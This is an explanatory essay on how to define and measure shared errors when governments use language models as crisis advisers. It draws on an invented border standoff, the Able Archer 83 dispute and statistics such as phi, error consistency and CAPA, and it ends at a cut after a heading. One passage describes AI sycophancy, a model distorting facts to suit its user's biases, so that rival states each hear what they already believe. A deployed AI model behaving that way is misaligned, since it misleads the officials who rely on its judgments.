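# Defining error when crisis and strategic judgments lack ground truth

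## Crisis judgments, model advisers and the missing answer key

A crisis judgment is an assessment or recommendation made during a confrontation between states. An intelligence analyst who reads a troop movement as a bluff makes one, and so does an adviser who tells a president to choose a blockade over an air strike. Governments have long relied on people for this work, but they now also experiment with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn patterns from large amounts of text and write answers to users' questions. Rival governments may come to consult similar or identical models, so it matters whether the models make the same mistakes.

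When models answer exam questions or read X-rays, correct answers exist, so a tester can count how often two models get the same items wrong. Crisis judgments seldom come with correct answers, because leaders conceal their intentions, sometimes permanently, and no one can observe how a response that no government tried would have turned out. Someone therefore has to define what counts as a mistake about a crisis before anyone can test whether two models share one.

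### Four questions about a border

Consider an invented case. State A announces a military exercise and, while it is under way, moves four brigades (somewhere between 12,000 and 20,000 soldiers) toward the border it shares with State B. The announcement settles little, since a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to announce an exercise first. State B's officials assemble a file of satellite images, intelligence reports and public statements, give it to an adviser, and ask four things:

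1. Will the brigades cross the border within 30 days?
2. Does State A's leadership intend to attack?
3. Would a public warning deter an attack?
4. What should State B do?

The four questions are of different kinds, though a staff officer would probably answer them all in one memo. Whether the brigades will cross calls for a forecast, which State B can check within a month. The leadership's intention is a fact about the present that a few people in State A's capital know and have strong reason to hide. The effect of a warning is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, and State B will see only one of those outcomes. What State B should do depends partly on what it wants and how much risk it will accept, so two well-informed advisers could disagree without either having a fact wrong.

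### Language models as advisers

Military staffs already use software called AI decision support systems for parts of this work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes these as systems that use a variety of AI tools to take in information, generate insights from it, share them and help carry out decisions. One of its examples is close to the border case. The system would alert a combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces in a region or function, to unusual behavior by an adversary, assess the risks and suggest ways to deter it. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System. With it, 20 people in one Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licenses. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart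 System* (Harper, 2026). Language models are only one of the tools a decision support system may contain.

General-purpose chatbots have spread even faster. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that now offers its staff Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about 500,000 did so nearly every day. The count is uncertain, because Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official figure that same week. Much of this use is office work, but the department also plans to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, and some such models already handle classified material. Vincent (2026), in *DOD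 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a hurried transfer of that classified work away from Anthropic.

The evidence on China consists mainly of procurement notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and examined those that concerned command, intelligence and targeting. Some were for systems that would forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others were for help with setting military objectives, and at least one was for planning support for commanders responding to major international events. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Later notices name particular language models. According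 to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency story on a US congressional investigation, the PLA in January 2026 sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen. These notices show what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether any officer has asked DeepSeek about an adversary's brigades.

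Officially, the PLA limits AI to supporting human commanders' decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found 153 articles in the PLA's official newspaper in 2025 that reserved the final decision for a human commander, up from 45 in 2018. In those articles, AI processes information and generates and screens options, and the commander chooses among them. Lim doubts that this arrangement is as secure as it sounds, because Xi Jinping has purged most of the senior officers whose experience it depends on.

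Even a commander who makes the final decision works from the options presented. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore lists unintended escalation among the risks of these systems even where a human formally remains in control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) observes that intelligence agencies and foreign ministries, like armed forces, are exploring AI as an aid in crises. The public record is fairly strong for targeting and office work but much thinner for advice about what an adversary intends.

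### Why the same fault on both sides could matter

One reason to think that American and Chinese advisers might share faults is distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, many of them about distillation, and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their systems. One military intelligence unit had GPT-3.5 summarize software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. An analyst who read over 60 of the papers told Reuters that the researchers were copying Western models' reasoning steps as well as their answers, for uses that included tactical decisions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models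 on an industrial scale. China rejects the accusations, and one of the six, Moonshot, denies that it built its Kimi K3 model this way.

The two sides may also use the same models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA's language models included some from OpenAI and Meta alongside Chinese ones. A government might not know about such an overlap, because a model whose developer has published its parameters can pass from one product to another under new names while keeping its original training and behavior. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes this point about Chinese models inside American businesses.

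None of this establishes that the advisers would make the same mistakes in a crisis. The tasks in the Reuters papers were narrow, several of the models were old, and a distilled model acquires only some of its teacher's abilities. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on questions of nuclear escalation and found that nearly every pair differed in their choices. Shared ancestry is a reason to look for shared mistakes, but their number has to be measured.

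Suppose, though, that both advisers in the border case share a bias toward treating any large exercise as cover for an attack. State B's adviser warns of an attack, and State B calls up its reserves and schedules its own exercise. State A's staff asks its model what State B is doing, and the model, which has the same bias, reports that State B is preparing to strike. State A sends more brigades. Each government now treats the other's precautions as evidence of a planned attack. As Payne recalls, the political scientist Robert Jervis described such spirals among human leaders. They can begin even when neither side wants a war. If only one of the two advisers had the bias, the other might have interpreted the first move as less threatening, and the escalation might have stopped there.

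A shared fault also undermines the usual remedy for a bad judgment, which is to get a second opinion. State B might consult a second model, or an ally might consult its own, and get the same warning. If the second model has the same fault as the first, the agreement will make officials more confident without giving them any new information.

A shared error can also help keep the peace. Suppose the advisers to State A and State B both underrate the chance of an attack. If State A is only holding an exercise, their mistaken view of exercises in general helps keep both sides from mobilizing, and the brigades go home, but the same view leaves State B unprepared if State A does mean to attack. Similar readings can help with signals as well. When State B issues a warning, it needs State A to understand which action would bring a response, and two staffs whose advisers interpret such statements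 alike are less likely to misunderstand each other. Probasco and colleagues worry more generally that growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could upset established ways of signaling and controlling escalation. Whether a shared error makes a crisis worse depends on the direction of the error and on what the other side is actually doing.

Two advisers can also share a fault and give opposite answers. In June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of AI "sycophancy," the tendency of a model to distort facts to suit its user's biases, according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. If both states used sycophantic advisers, State B's officials, who suspect an attack, would hear that one is coming, while State A's officials, who believe the exercise looks harmless, would hear that nobody could mistake it for a threat. A tester who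 looked only for matching answers would miss the shared fault.

### What a tester would need to know

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the judgments being tested. If State B relies on its adviser to conclude that State A meant to attack, it cannot then use that conclusion to grade the adviser. A question resolves when its answer is known well enough to score earlier judgments against it. The question about crossing resolves by day 30, but the question about intention may resolve decades later, if State A opens its archives, or never. An answer key is the list of correct answers to a set of questions.

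When there is an answer key, an error is an answer that differs from it. Two models agree when they give the same answer, whether right or wrong, so two models that answer every question correctly agree completely but share no errors.

Correlated error is a narrower idea. Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same questions more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss about a fifth of the 20 questions the first one missed, so both would be wrong on about 4. If both are wrong on 15, their errors are strongly correlated. Each model scores 80 out of 100 in either case, so a tester can't work out the overlap from the scores alone. To count it, the tester needs the answer key to identify which answers were wrong.

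When there is no answer key, testers score answers against a yardstick, which is whatever stands in for the true answer. It can be the eventual outcome, the opinion of an expert panel, or a rule that sound answers must obey. Any yardstick can be wrong. If a panel overrates State A's aggressiveness, it will mark down a model that correctly identifies the exercise as an exercise. If two models both identify it correctly, the panel will wrongly record a shared mistake.

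In the border example, State B's model adviser gives four answers: the brigades will probably cross unless something stops them, State A's leadership intends to attack, a public warning would deter the attack, and State B should issue one. A tester gives the same file and questions to the model that State A's staff uses and gets the same four answers. State B issues the warning, and thirty days later the brigades are back in their barracks. Perhaps the warning worked and both models were correct, or perhaps State A never meant to attack and both models misidentified an ordinary exercise as the start of a war. From the two memos and the brigades' withdrawal, State B's officials cannot yet tell whether the models made the same mistake.

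## What it means for each kind of crisis judgment to be wrong

State B's officials cannot grade the two memos as a whole, because the four answers in them could be wrong in different ways.

| Kind of judgment | Example | What would make it true | When anyone could know | What full archives would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of an event | The brigades will cross within 30 days | They cross within 30 days | By day 30 | Whether a stated probability, such as 70%, was the right one |
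| Claim about a present fact | State A's leadership intends to attack | The leaders' plans and dispositions on the day of the judgment | At once for some facts; after decades, or never, for intent | What undecided leaders would have done |
| Causal claim | A public warning would deter an attack | State A attacks if State B keeps quiet and holds back if State B warns | When a warning fails; otherwise never directly | What would have followed the course State B did not take |
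| Recommendation | State B should issue a warning | No other available option would serve State B's goals better | Never directly | How the other options would have turned out |

### Forecasts of events

The forecast is true if the brigades cross within 30 days and false if they don't, provided that someone has defined beforehand what counts as crossing. For example, a patrol might stray 200 metres over the line and turn back, and the definition should settle whether that counts. Officials who decide such cases afterwards will be tempted to favor their own adviser, so they should define the terms when they ask the question. Real intelligence forecasts are often too vague to score.

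A forecast can also change the event it predicts. State B's warning may have sent the brigades home, so their return does not show that the forecast of a crossing was unsound. An adviser's forecasts are therefore harder to score when clients act on them.

The political scientist Jack Levy described the general problem for historians in a note to *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983). Later events can seem to confirm a judgment that was false when a government made it. An exaggerated fear can set off a spiral that makes a peaceful neighbor hostile, and misplaced trust can calm a hostile one. Levy's remedy is to ask whether the judgment was accurate when it was made. Otherwise, an adviser could wrongly report that State A was about to attack, start a war through the resulting mobilization, and get credit for predicting it.

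### Present facts and intent

Some judgments about the present are easy to grade. For example, an inspector could check whether State A's trucks carry live ammunition or blanks. Judgments about intent are harder to grade because they concern what people would do later, in circumstances that may never arise.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) defined a state's intentions as how it feels it will act in a wide range of future circumstances, which is usually much looser than a war plan. He added that leaders may not know how they would act, but set that difficulty aside, which a tester can't do. Suppose that State A's president sincerely expects to send the brigades home, but would order an attack on seeing State B call up its reserves, a possibility the president has never considered. State A has no intention of attacking if we go by the president's own expectations, but if we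 go by what the president would do, it will attack if it sees State B call up its reserves, which State B's adviser may be about to recommend. A diary could confirm the peaceful expectation, but no document would record a reaction that the president had never considered.

State A's leaders may also disagree with one another. Suppose three people decide, and each ranks the options from best to worst. The first ranks them attack, threaten, withdraw; the second ranks them threaten, withdraw, attack; and the third ranks them withdraw, attack, threaten. Two of the three then prefer attacking to threatening, two prefer threatening to withdrawing, and two prefer withdrawing to attacking. The group has no settled preference, and State A's behavior may depend on the order in which they discuss the options. Levy cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on this problem and one way around it, treating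 a single dominant leader as the state, which works only where such a leader exists.

Even opening the archives may not settle whether a judgment was wrong. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives the example of Germany before the First World War. Two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed about what Germany wanted, and Britain based its policy on one of their answers. Seven decades after the war, Jervis thought historians still could not be sure that answer was correct. If State A launches a surprise attack, State B may have misread A's goals, or it may have understood them and misread the situation. For example, A's president may never have wanted a border province but feared a coup without a quick victory. Jervis found these explanations hard to separate afterwards, and noted that officials usually decide they misjudged the other side's motives.

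Historians also struggle to establish what a leader believed, since leaders hide their views and sometimes form them to fit what they have already done. People who test language models have an advantage here because they can keep the exact question and answer.

### Able Archer 83

The dispute over Able Archer 83 shows that a question about what leaders believed can stay open for decades. Able Archer 83 was an annual NATO exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, at a very tense point in the Cold War. Headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The dispute is whether Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real nuclear strike.

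In May 1984, the CIA and other American agencies issued a joint estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). The analysts believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Soviet forces as a whole had not moved to combat readiness, and Soviet diplomatic messages did not sound fearful. The analysts interpreted Moscow's public talk of war mainly as propaganda to discredit American policy. They also admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and about how Moscow interpreted American exercises, although their judgment largely depended on both.

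Six years later, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) came close to the opposite conclusion. The Board, which advises the White House, had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its evidence included an account from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had defected to Britain, of orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. It also had evidence that the Soviets had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and had suspended most flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft free for combat. William Casey, the CIA director, had argued in June 1984 that some Soviet measures, such as delaying troop rotations, sacrificed too much to be mere bluster. The Board had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of the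 worry hard to gauge. It offered its account as a plausible interpretation that others should reexamine.

When the government released the Board's report, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) called it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real, because only the Board had seen all the American intelligence files. But access to American files helps only so much in determining what people in Moscow believed.

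Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used Warsaw Pact records, mostly East German and Czechoslovak, and interviews with former Soviet officials. An East German military briefing had described the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Board had relied heavily on RYaN, the KGB's project for detecting a surprise attack, but Miles found that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. The Soviet Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business. Miles concluded that the 1984 analysts had been right that Soviet leaders did not take the idea of an imminent attack seriously.

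Miles has the better evidence on whether the top leaders expected a strike that week, since much of it comes from the Soviet side, whose beliefs are in dispute. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and some of the interviews took place more than 20 years after the exercise. One of Miles's arguments also depends on a disputed date. Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when frightened commanders should have been most watchful. The Advisory Board said the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November and the alert was over by the 11th.

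Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has supplied evidence for both sides. He reported that NATO showed no sign of preparing for war, but his later statements included one in 2015 that the Soviets had been completely convinced a strike was coming. Jones and Barrass (2017) disagreed over these later statements in an exchange of letters, *War Scare*. Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that many Soviet people were scared but that the leaders and the General Staff did not expect an attack. Jones thought documents that were still secret might make the episode look more dangerous, but Barrass doubted it. In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) accepted the main finding of Miles's article but questioned whether the case was a good test of nuclear stability, since the Soviets knew the exercise well and it may not have been much of a provocation.

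Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question "Did the Soviets fear an attack?", which has no single answer until someone specifies which Soviets, how soon they feared an attack and how strongly they feared it. The 1984 analysts denied that Soviet leaders thought war was imminent, but believed they were seriously concerned about the American military buildup. The Board believed that the leaders thought a first strike was becoming more likely. Miles describes leaders who feared that the United States would eventually be able to strike without risking retaliation. These claims overlap a good deal.

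Suppose a tester gives two language models the intelligence file from 1983, and both answer that Soviet leaders are not worried about a strike. The models have made the same mistake if the tester grades them against the Advisory Board's report, but both are correct if the tester uses Miles's article instead.

### Whether a warning would work

The claim that a public warning would deter an attack combines two predictions, that State A will attack if State B stays silent and that it won't if State B issues a warning. If State A attacks after a warning, the deterrence claim is false. If State A withdraws its brigades after a warning, the second prediction held but the first remains untested. The deterrence claim is therefore easier to refute than to confirm.

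Historians face the same problem whenever they say that one event caused another. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that causal claims about a single case depend on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened without the supposed cause. The imagined change also has to be compatible with the facts the historian holds constant. For example, State B might have kept quiet only if its government had been weaker, which would have made State A more tempted to attack. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out several tests for a good counterfactual, including that it should rewrite as little history as possible.

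Archives can help show whether a warning worked. If State A's records include an order recalling the brigades, dated the day before the warning, the warning did not cause the recall. Minutes showing that generals called off an attack because of the warning would be good but not conclusive evidence that it worked, because the same generals might have called off the attack a week later anyway, when their bridging equipment failed to arrive.

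Arguments about whether misperception causes wars depend on counterfactuals of this kind. Jervis asked which misperceptions would have had to be corrected to prevent the two world wars, and concluded that hypothetical questions can't be answered conclusively. Levy cautions that a government's exaggerated fear and its decision to strike first may both result from a deeper conflict, in which case the fear did not cause the war.

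### Advice

Anyone who calls State B's warning a mistake has to say what State B wanted and what else it could have done. Suppose its officials put the chance of an attack at 20% and express their goals as losses from 0 to 100. If they wait, they lose 100 in an attack and nothing otherwise. If they mobilize, they lose 40 in an attack and 10 otherwise, because mobilizing is expensive and offends State A. Assume mobilizing does not change the chance of an attack. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the expected loss from mobilizing is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. Mobilizing is the better choice, even though an attack is unlikely. If the officials cared more about good relations and set the loss from a needless mobilization at 20, the expected loss from mobilizing would rise to 24, and waiting would be the better choice.

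The Advisory Board wanted American analysts to compare interpretations of Soviet behavior by roughly estimating the chance that each was correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. An analyst could then consider propaganda the most likely explanation and still advise caution, because provoking the Soviet Union if it was frightened would be much worse than indulging it if it was bluffing.

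This arithmetic shows which option looked better beforehand, but not which would have turned out better. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The Board judged that the officers involved had acted correctly, though "out of instinct, not informed guidance." Nobody disputes the goal of avoiding nuclear war, but we don't know what would have followed an American alert. It might have led to very little if the Soviet leaders were as calm as Miles believes.

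The exercise's peaceful end does not show that Perroots chose well, since a crisis can end peacefully even after reckless advice. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result. It is distinct from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one would have predicted a known result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave people descriptions of decisions, such as a doctor's choice to operate, and varied only the outcome. People rated the thinking behind the same decision more highly when the result was good. The same bias could make the best advice available look poor if war followed it.

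### Three senses of error

In ordinary speech, "the adviser was wrong" can mean any of three things. An outcome miss is a judgment that does not match what happened or what was true. An evidential error is a judgment that the evidence available at the time did not support, whatever happened later. A decision error is advice that serves the stated goals worse than another available option would have. Decision errors depend on how the options would actually have turned out, so advice that looked best at the time can still be one. A reckless recommendation that happens to work is an evidential error but not a decision error.

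Jervis distinguished the first two by asking whether to judge perceptions by outcomes or by the reasoning that produced them. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubted that he had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the officials who disagreed. Twenty years before writing about Vansittart, Jervis had made a similar comparison between Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each new piece of evidence to what they already believed, and Churchill's beliefs happened to be true. Jervis noted that the view that later proves wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time, or more.

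Each kind of error can occur without the other two. Suppose State B's file shows that the brigades across its border have a week's rations and no field hospitals, and are on an exercise they hold every spring. The adviser forecasts that they will not cross and recommends quietly reinforcing the border posts. On day 12, a colonel leads a brigade across without orders. The reinforced posts hold, and no other option would have served State B better. The forecast was an outcome miss, but the evidence supported it and the advice was good.

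In another version, the file shows field hospitals, bridging equipment and canceled leave. Because a State A newspaper called the exercise friendly, the adviser forecasts that the brigades will not cross and recommends doing nothing. On day 5, State A's president dies of a stroke, and the successor recalls the brigades. The forecast came true, and any other response would have wasted money. The adviser still made an evidential error, because the file pointed toward an attack and a newspaper's description was no reason to dismiss that evidence.

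The harmless spring exercise can also illustrate a decision error alone. The adviser correctly says that State A does not intend to attack. State A has ignored public warnings five years in a row, so the adviser recommends issuing one to reassure State B's voters. This year State A takes offense and cancels a trade agreement that mattered more to State B than calming its voters. Silence would have served State B better, though nothing in the file indicated this. Because the case is invented, its author can stipulate what silence would have achieved. A real State B might suspect that the warning had led to the cancellation, but it could not be certain.

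The Advisory Board made two of these charges against the 1984 estimate. It thought the analysts' conclusion was false, which is an outcome miss, but conceded that someone could reasonably have rated propaganda the most likely explanation at the time. Its evidential complaint was mainly that the analysts were overconfident, because they had categorically ruled out Soviet fear while knowing little about the leaders' thinking. If Miles is right, there was no outcome miss, but the complaint about overconfidence could still be fair.

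### Why one event cannot refute a 70% forecast

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a crossing at 70%, and the brigades go home. A tester who treats anything above 50% as a "yes" will record an outcome miss. But events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Jervis applied the same reasoning to intent. If a statesman thinks another country is probably aggressive, and it later proves not to have been, the judgment that it was probably aggressive may still have been right.

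A single event provides some evidence, but it is weak. If a rival adviser had put the chance of a crossing at 30%, the brigades' return would favor the rival by 7 to 3, because the rival's forecast gave it a 70% chance and the first adviser's gave it 30%. Even over ten separate crises, an adviser whose 70% forecasts are exactly right has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer of the ten events happen. Over 100 independent forecasts, the expected number of events is 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. A count of 50 would then be strong evidence that the adviser's figure was too high, but State B will not have 100 comparable crises with State A.

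If State A's model had also estimated 70%, the tester would record a shared outcome miss. The two models would share an evidential error only if the file did not justify 70%. If it justified only 20%, for example, both models would have overstated the danger, and this would be true even if the brigades had crossed.

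## Correlated error where the answers are known

When the answers are known, a tester can count the mistakes that two models share. Suppose the tester gives both models 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known, such as whether a specific military unit crossed a specific border by a certain date. Each model gets 20 wrong, including 12 that both get wrong.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
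|---|---|---|
| First model right | 72 | 8 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 12 |

Both models are wrong on 12% of the questions (the joint error rate), whereas independent errors would have produced about 4%. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time (12 of 20), compared with 20% of the questions overall. An official who uses the second model to check the first should consider this 60% rate as well as the joint error rate.

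### Phi and error consistency

Researchers usually condense such a table into a single number so that they can compare many pairs of models. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, with a one for every question that a model gets wrong. If p1 and p2 are the two error rates and p12 is the joint error rate, then

phi = (p12 − p1 × p2) / √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

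For the pair above, phi is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. A phi of 0 means the models share as many mistakes as chance would produce, and a phi of 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

Error consistency starts from a different measure, the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to test whether image-recognition networks make the same mistakes as people. In the example, the models are both right or both wrong on 84 questions. The share expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Error consistency divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The calculation is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, applied to records of right and wrong answers.

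Subtracting chance matters because accurate models overlap heavily even when they are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two that are each right half the time. After this correction, Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' mistakes matched one another more closely than people's did, but that the mistakes of networks and people matched barely more than chance on two of three sets of altered images. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy.

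Phi and error consistency are equal when the two models have the same error rate, and they diverge when one model is much better than the other. Suppose that on a 100-question test the first model misses 10 questions and the second misses 40, including all 10 that the first missed. Phi is then 0.41 and error consistency is 0.29, both moderate values. But the second model is useless as a check on the first, because it is wrong whenever the first is wrong. A tester should therefore report the joint error rate and each model's separate error rate along with either measure.

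The number of questions also affects how reliable phi is. If two models' errors were independent, phi would typically differ from zero by about 0.1 on a test of 100 questions, so a value of 0.5 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. On 20 questions, it would typically differ by more than 0.2. A tester with a short list of resolved crises could easily mistake a chance correlation for a shared fault, or miss a real one.

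### Agreement on the same wrong answer

If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. With more than two options, they can give different wrong answers. For example, if State A's brigades are on an exercise, one model advising State B might answer that they are preparing an invasion, and another that they are preparing a coup at home. These errors would push State B toward different responses.

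Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used models' published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

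When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random picking would produce. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for these connections. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

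These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could fail together on only three questions in a thousand, choose the same wrong answer on all three, and score 100%. A high figure shows that models tend to choose the same wrong answer when both fail, but not that they fail together more often than chance would produce.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combined the two matters in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA counts a match only when two models give the same answer, right or wrong. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, assuming that each spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Finally, it divides the remainder by its largest possible value, as error consistency does.

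Suppose the 100 questions in the example had four options each, and the models chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions that both missed. They would agree on 72 + 9 = 81% of the questions. Chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 65.3%, and CAPA would be (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45. If the models had matched on 4 of the 12, as random picking would produce, CAPA would fall to 0.31, staying above zero because the models would still miss the same questions. Error consistency ignores which wrong option a model chooses, so it would be 0.5 in both cases. On yes-or-no questions with a single answer from each model, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

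CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. If two models put 49% and 51% on "yes," they give opposite answers when forced to choose, though their views hardly differ. Using the probabilities is an advantage for crisis forecasts, because State B should be about equally worried whether an adviser says 49% or 51%.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before on exam questions instead of crisis files, so their exact figures are weak evidence about the advisers that governments might use now.

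### Residuals

Many judgments are numbers, such as a 70% chance of a crossing or an estimate of how many soldiers are at the border. For these, a tester can subtract the known answer from each model's answer to get its residual, then correlate the two models' residuals across questions. A positive correlation means that when one model's residual is higher than its average, the other's tends to be too.

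Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the models' scores with their own ratings of 450 résumé-job pairs and found that the models' residuals correlated at roughly 0.65. They acknowledged that such ratings are subjective.

In a larger test, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions whose numerical answers people can only estimate roughly. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 counts as an error of +1. Each model's errors on each question were averaged over its repeated answers, and these averages correlated at 0.83 between different models. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated that figure, as did a tendency in all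 the models to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After adjustments for both, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

Correlation measures how errors vary from question to question and ignores their average size, so it can miss a kind of error that matters in crises. Suppose two advisers both add exactly 30 percentage points to the warranted chance of attack in every crisis. They share a serious mistake, but their errors never vary, so the covariance between them is zero. Detecting this mistake requires comparing each model's average error with zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič did so and found that all 15 models' average errors pointed upward, 10 of them by more than chance could readily explain. Averaging the models' answers did not reduce this shared bias.

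### How many votes a panel is worth

A government could consult a whole panel of models and take a vote. The effective number of votes estimates how many independent models would be worth as much as the panel. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance v, and every pair's errors correlate at r. The average of their errors then has variance

(v / k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average of n independent models would have variance v / n. Setting the two variances equal gives n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]. The two models in the example, with r = 0.5, are equivalent to 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 independent models. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so a panel whose errors correlate at 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent models.

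*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including American models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli scored the models against the majority answer of 100 people. The average phi between models was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could not have raised that number above about 2.6. Kohli used phi instead of kappa because the formula requires an ordinary correlation.

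The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare with independent errors.

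Choosing models from different companies did very little to reduce correlated error. Pairs from the same company had an average phi of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and one of them paired a model from France's Mistral with one from China's DeepSeek. If errors in crisis judgments were correlated in the same way, two states could not assume that buying from different suppliers had given them independent advisers. This study cannot show that they are, because deciding whether one sentence follows from another is very different from judging an adversary's intentions.

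The formula describes how much an average varies, so it also leaves out any bias that all the panel's members share. If nine advisers each exaggerated the threat by 30 points on average, with independent scatter around that error, they would count as nine full votes, but their combined estimate would consistently be about 30 points too high.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

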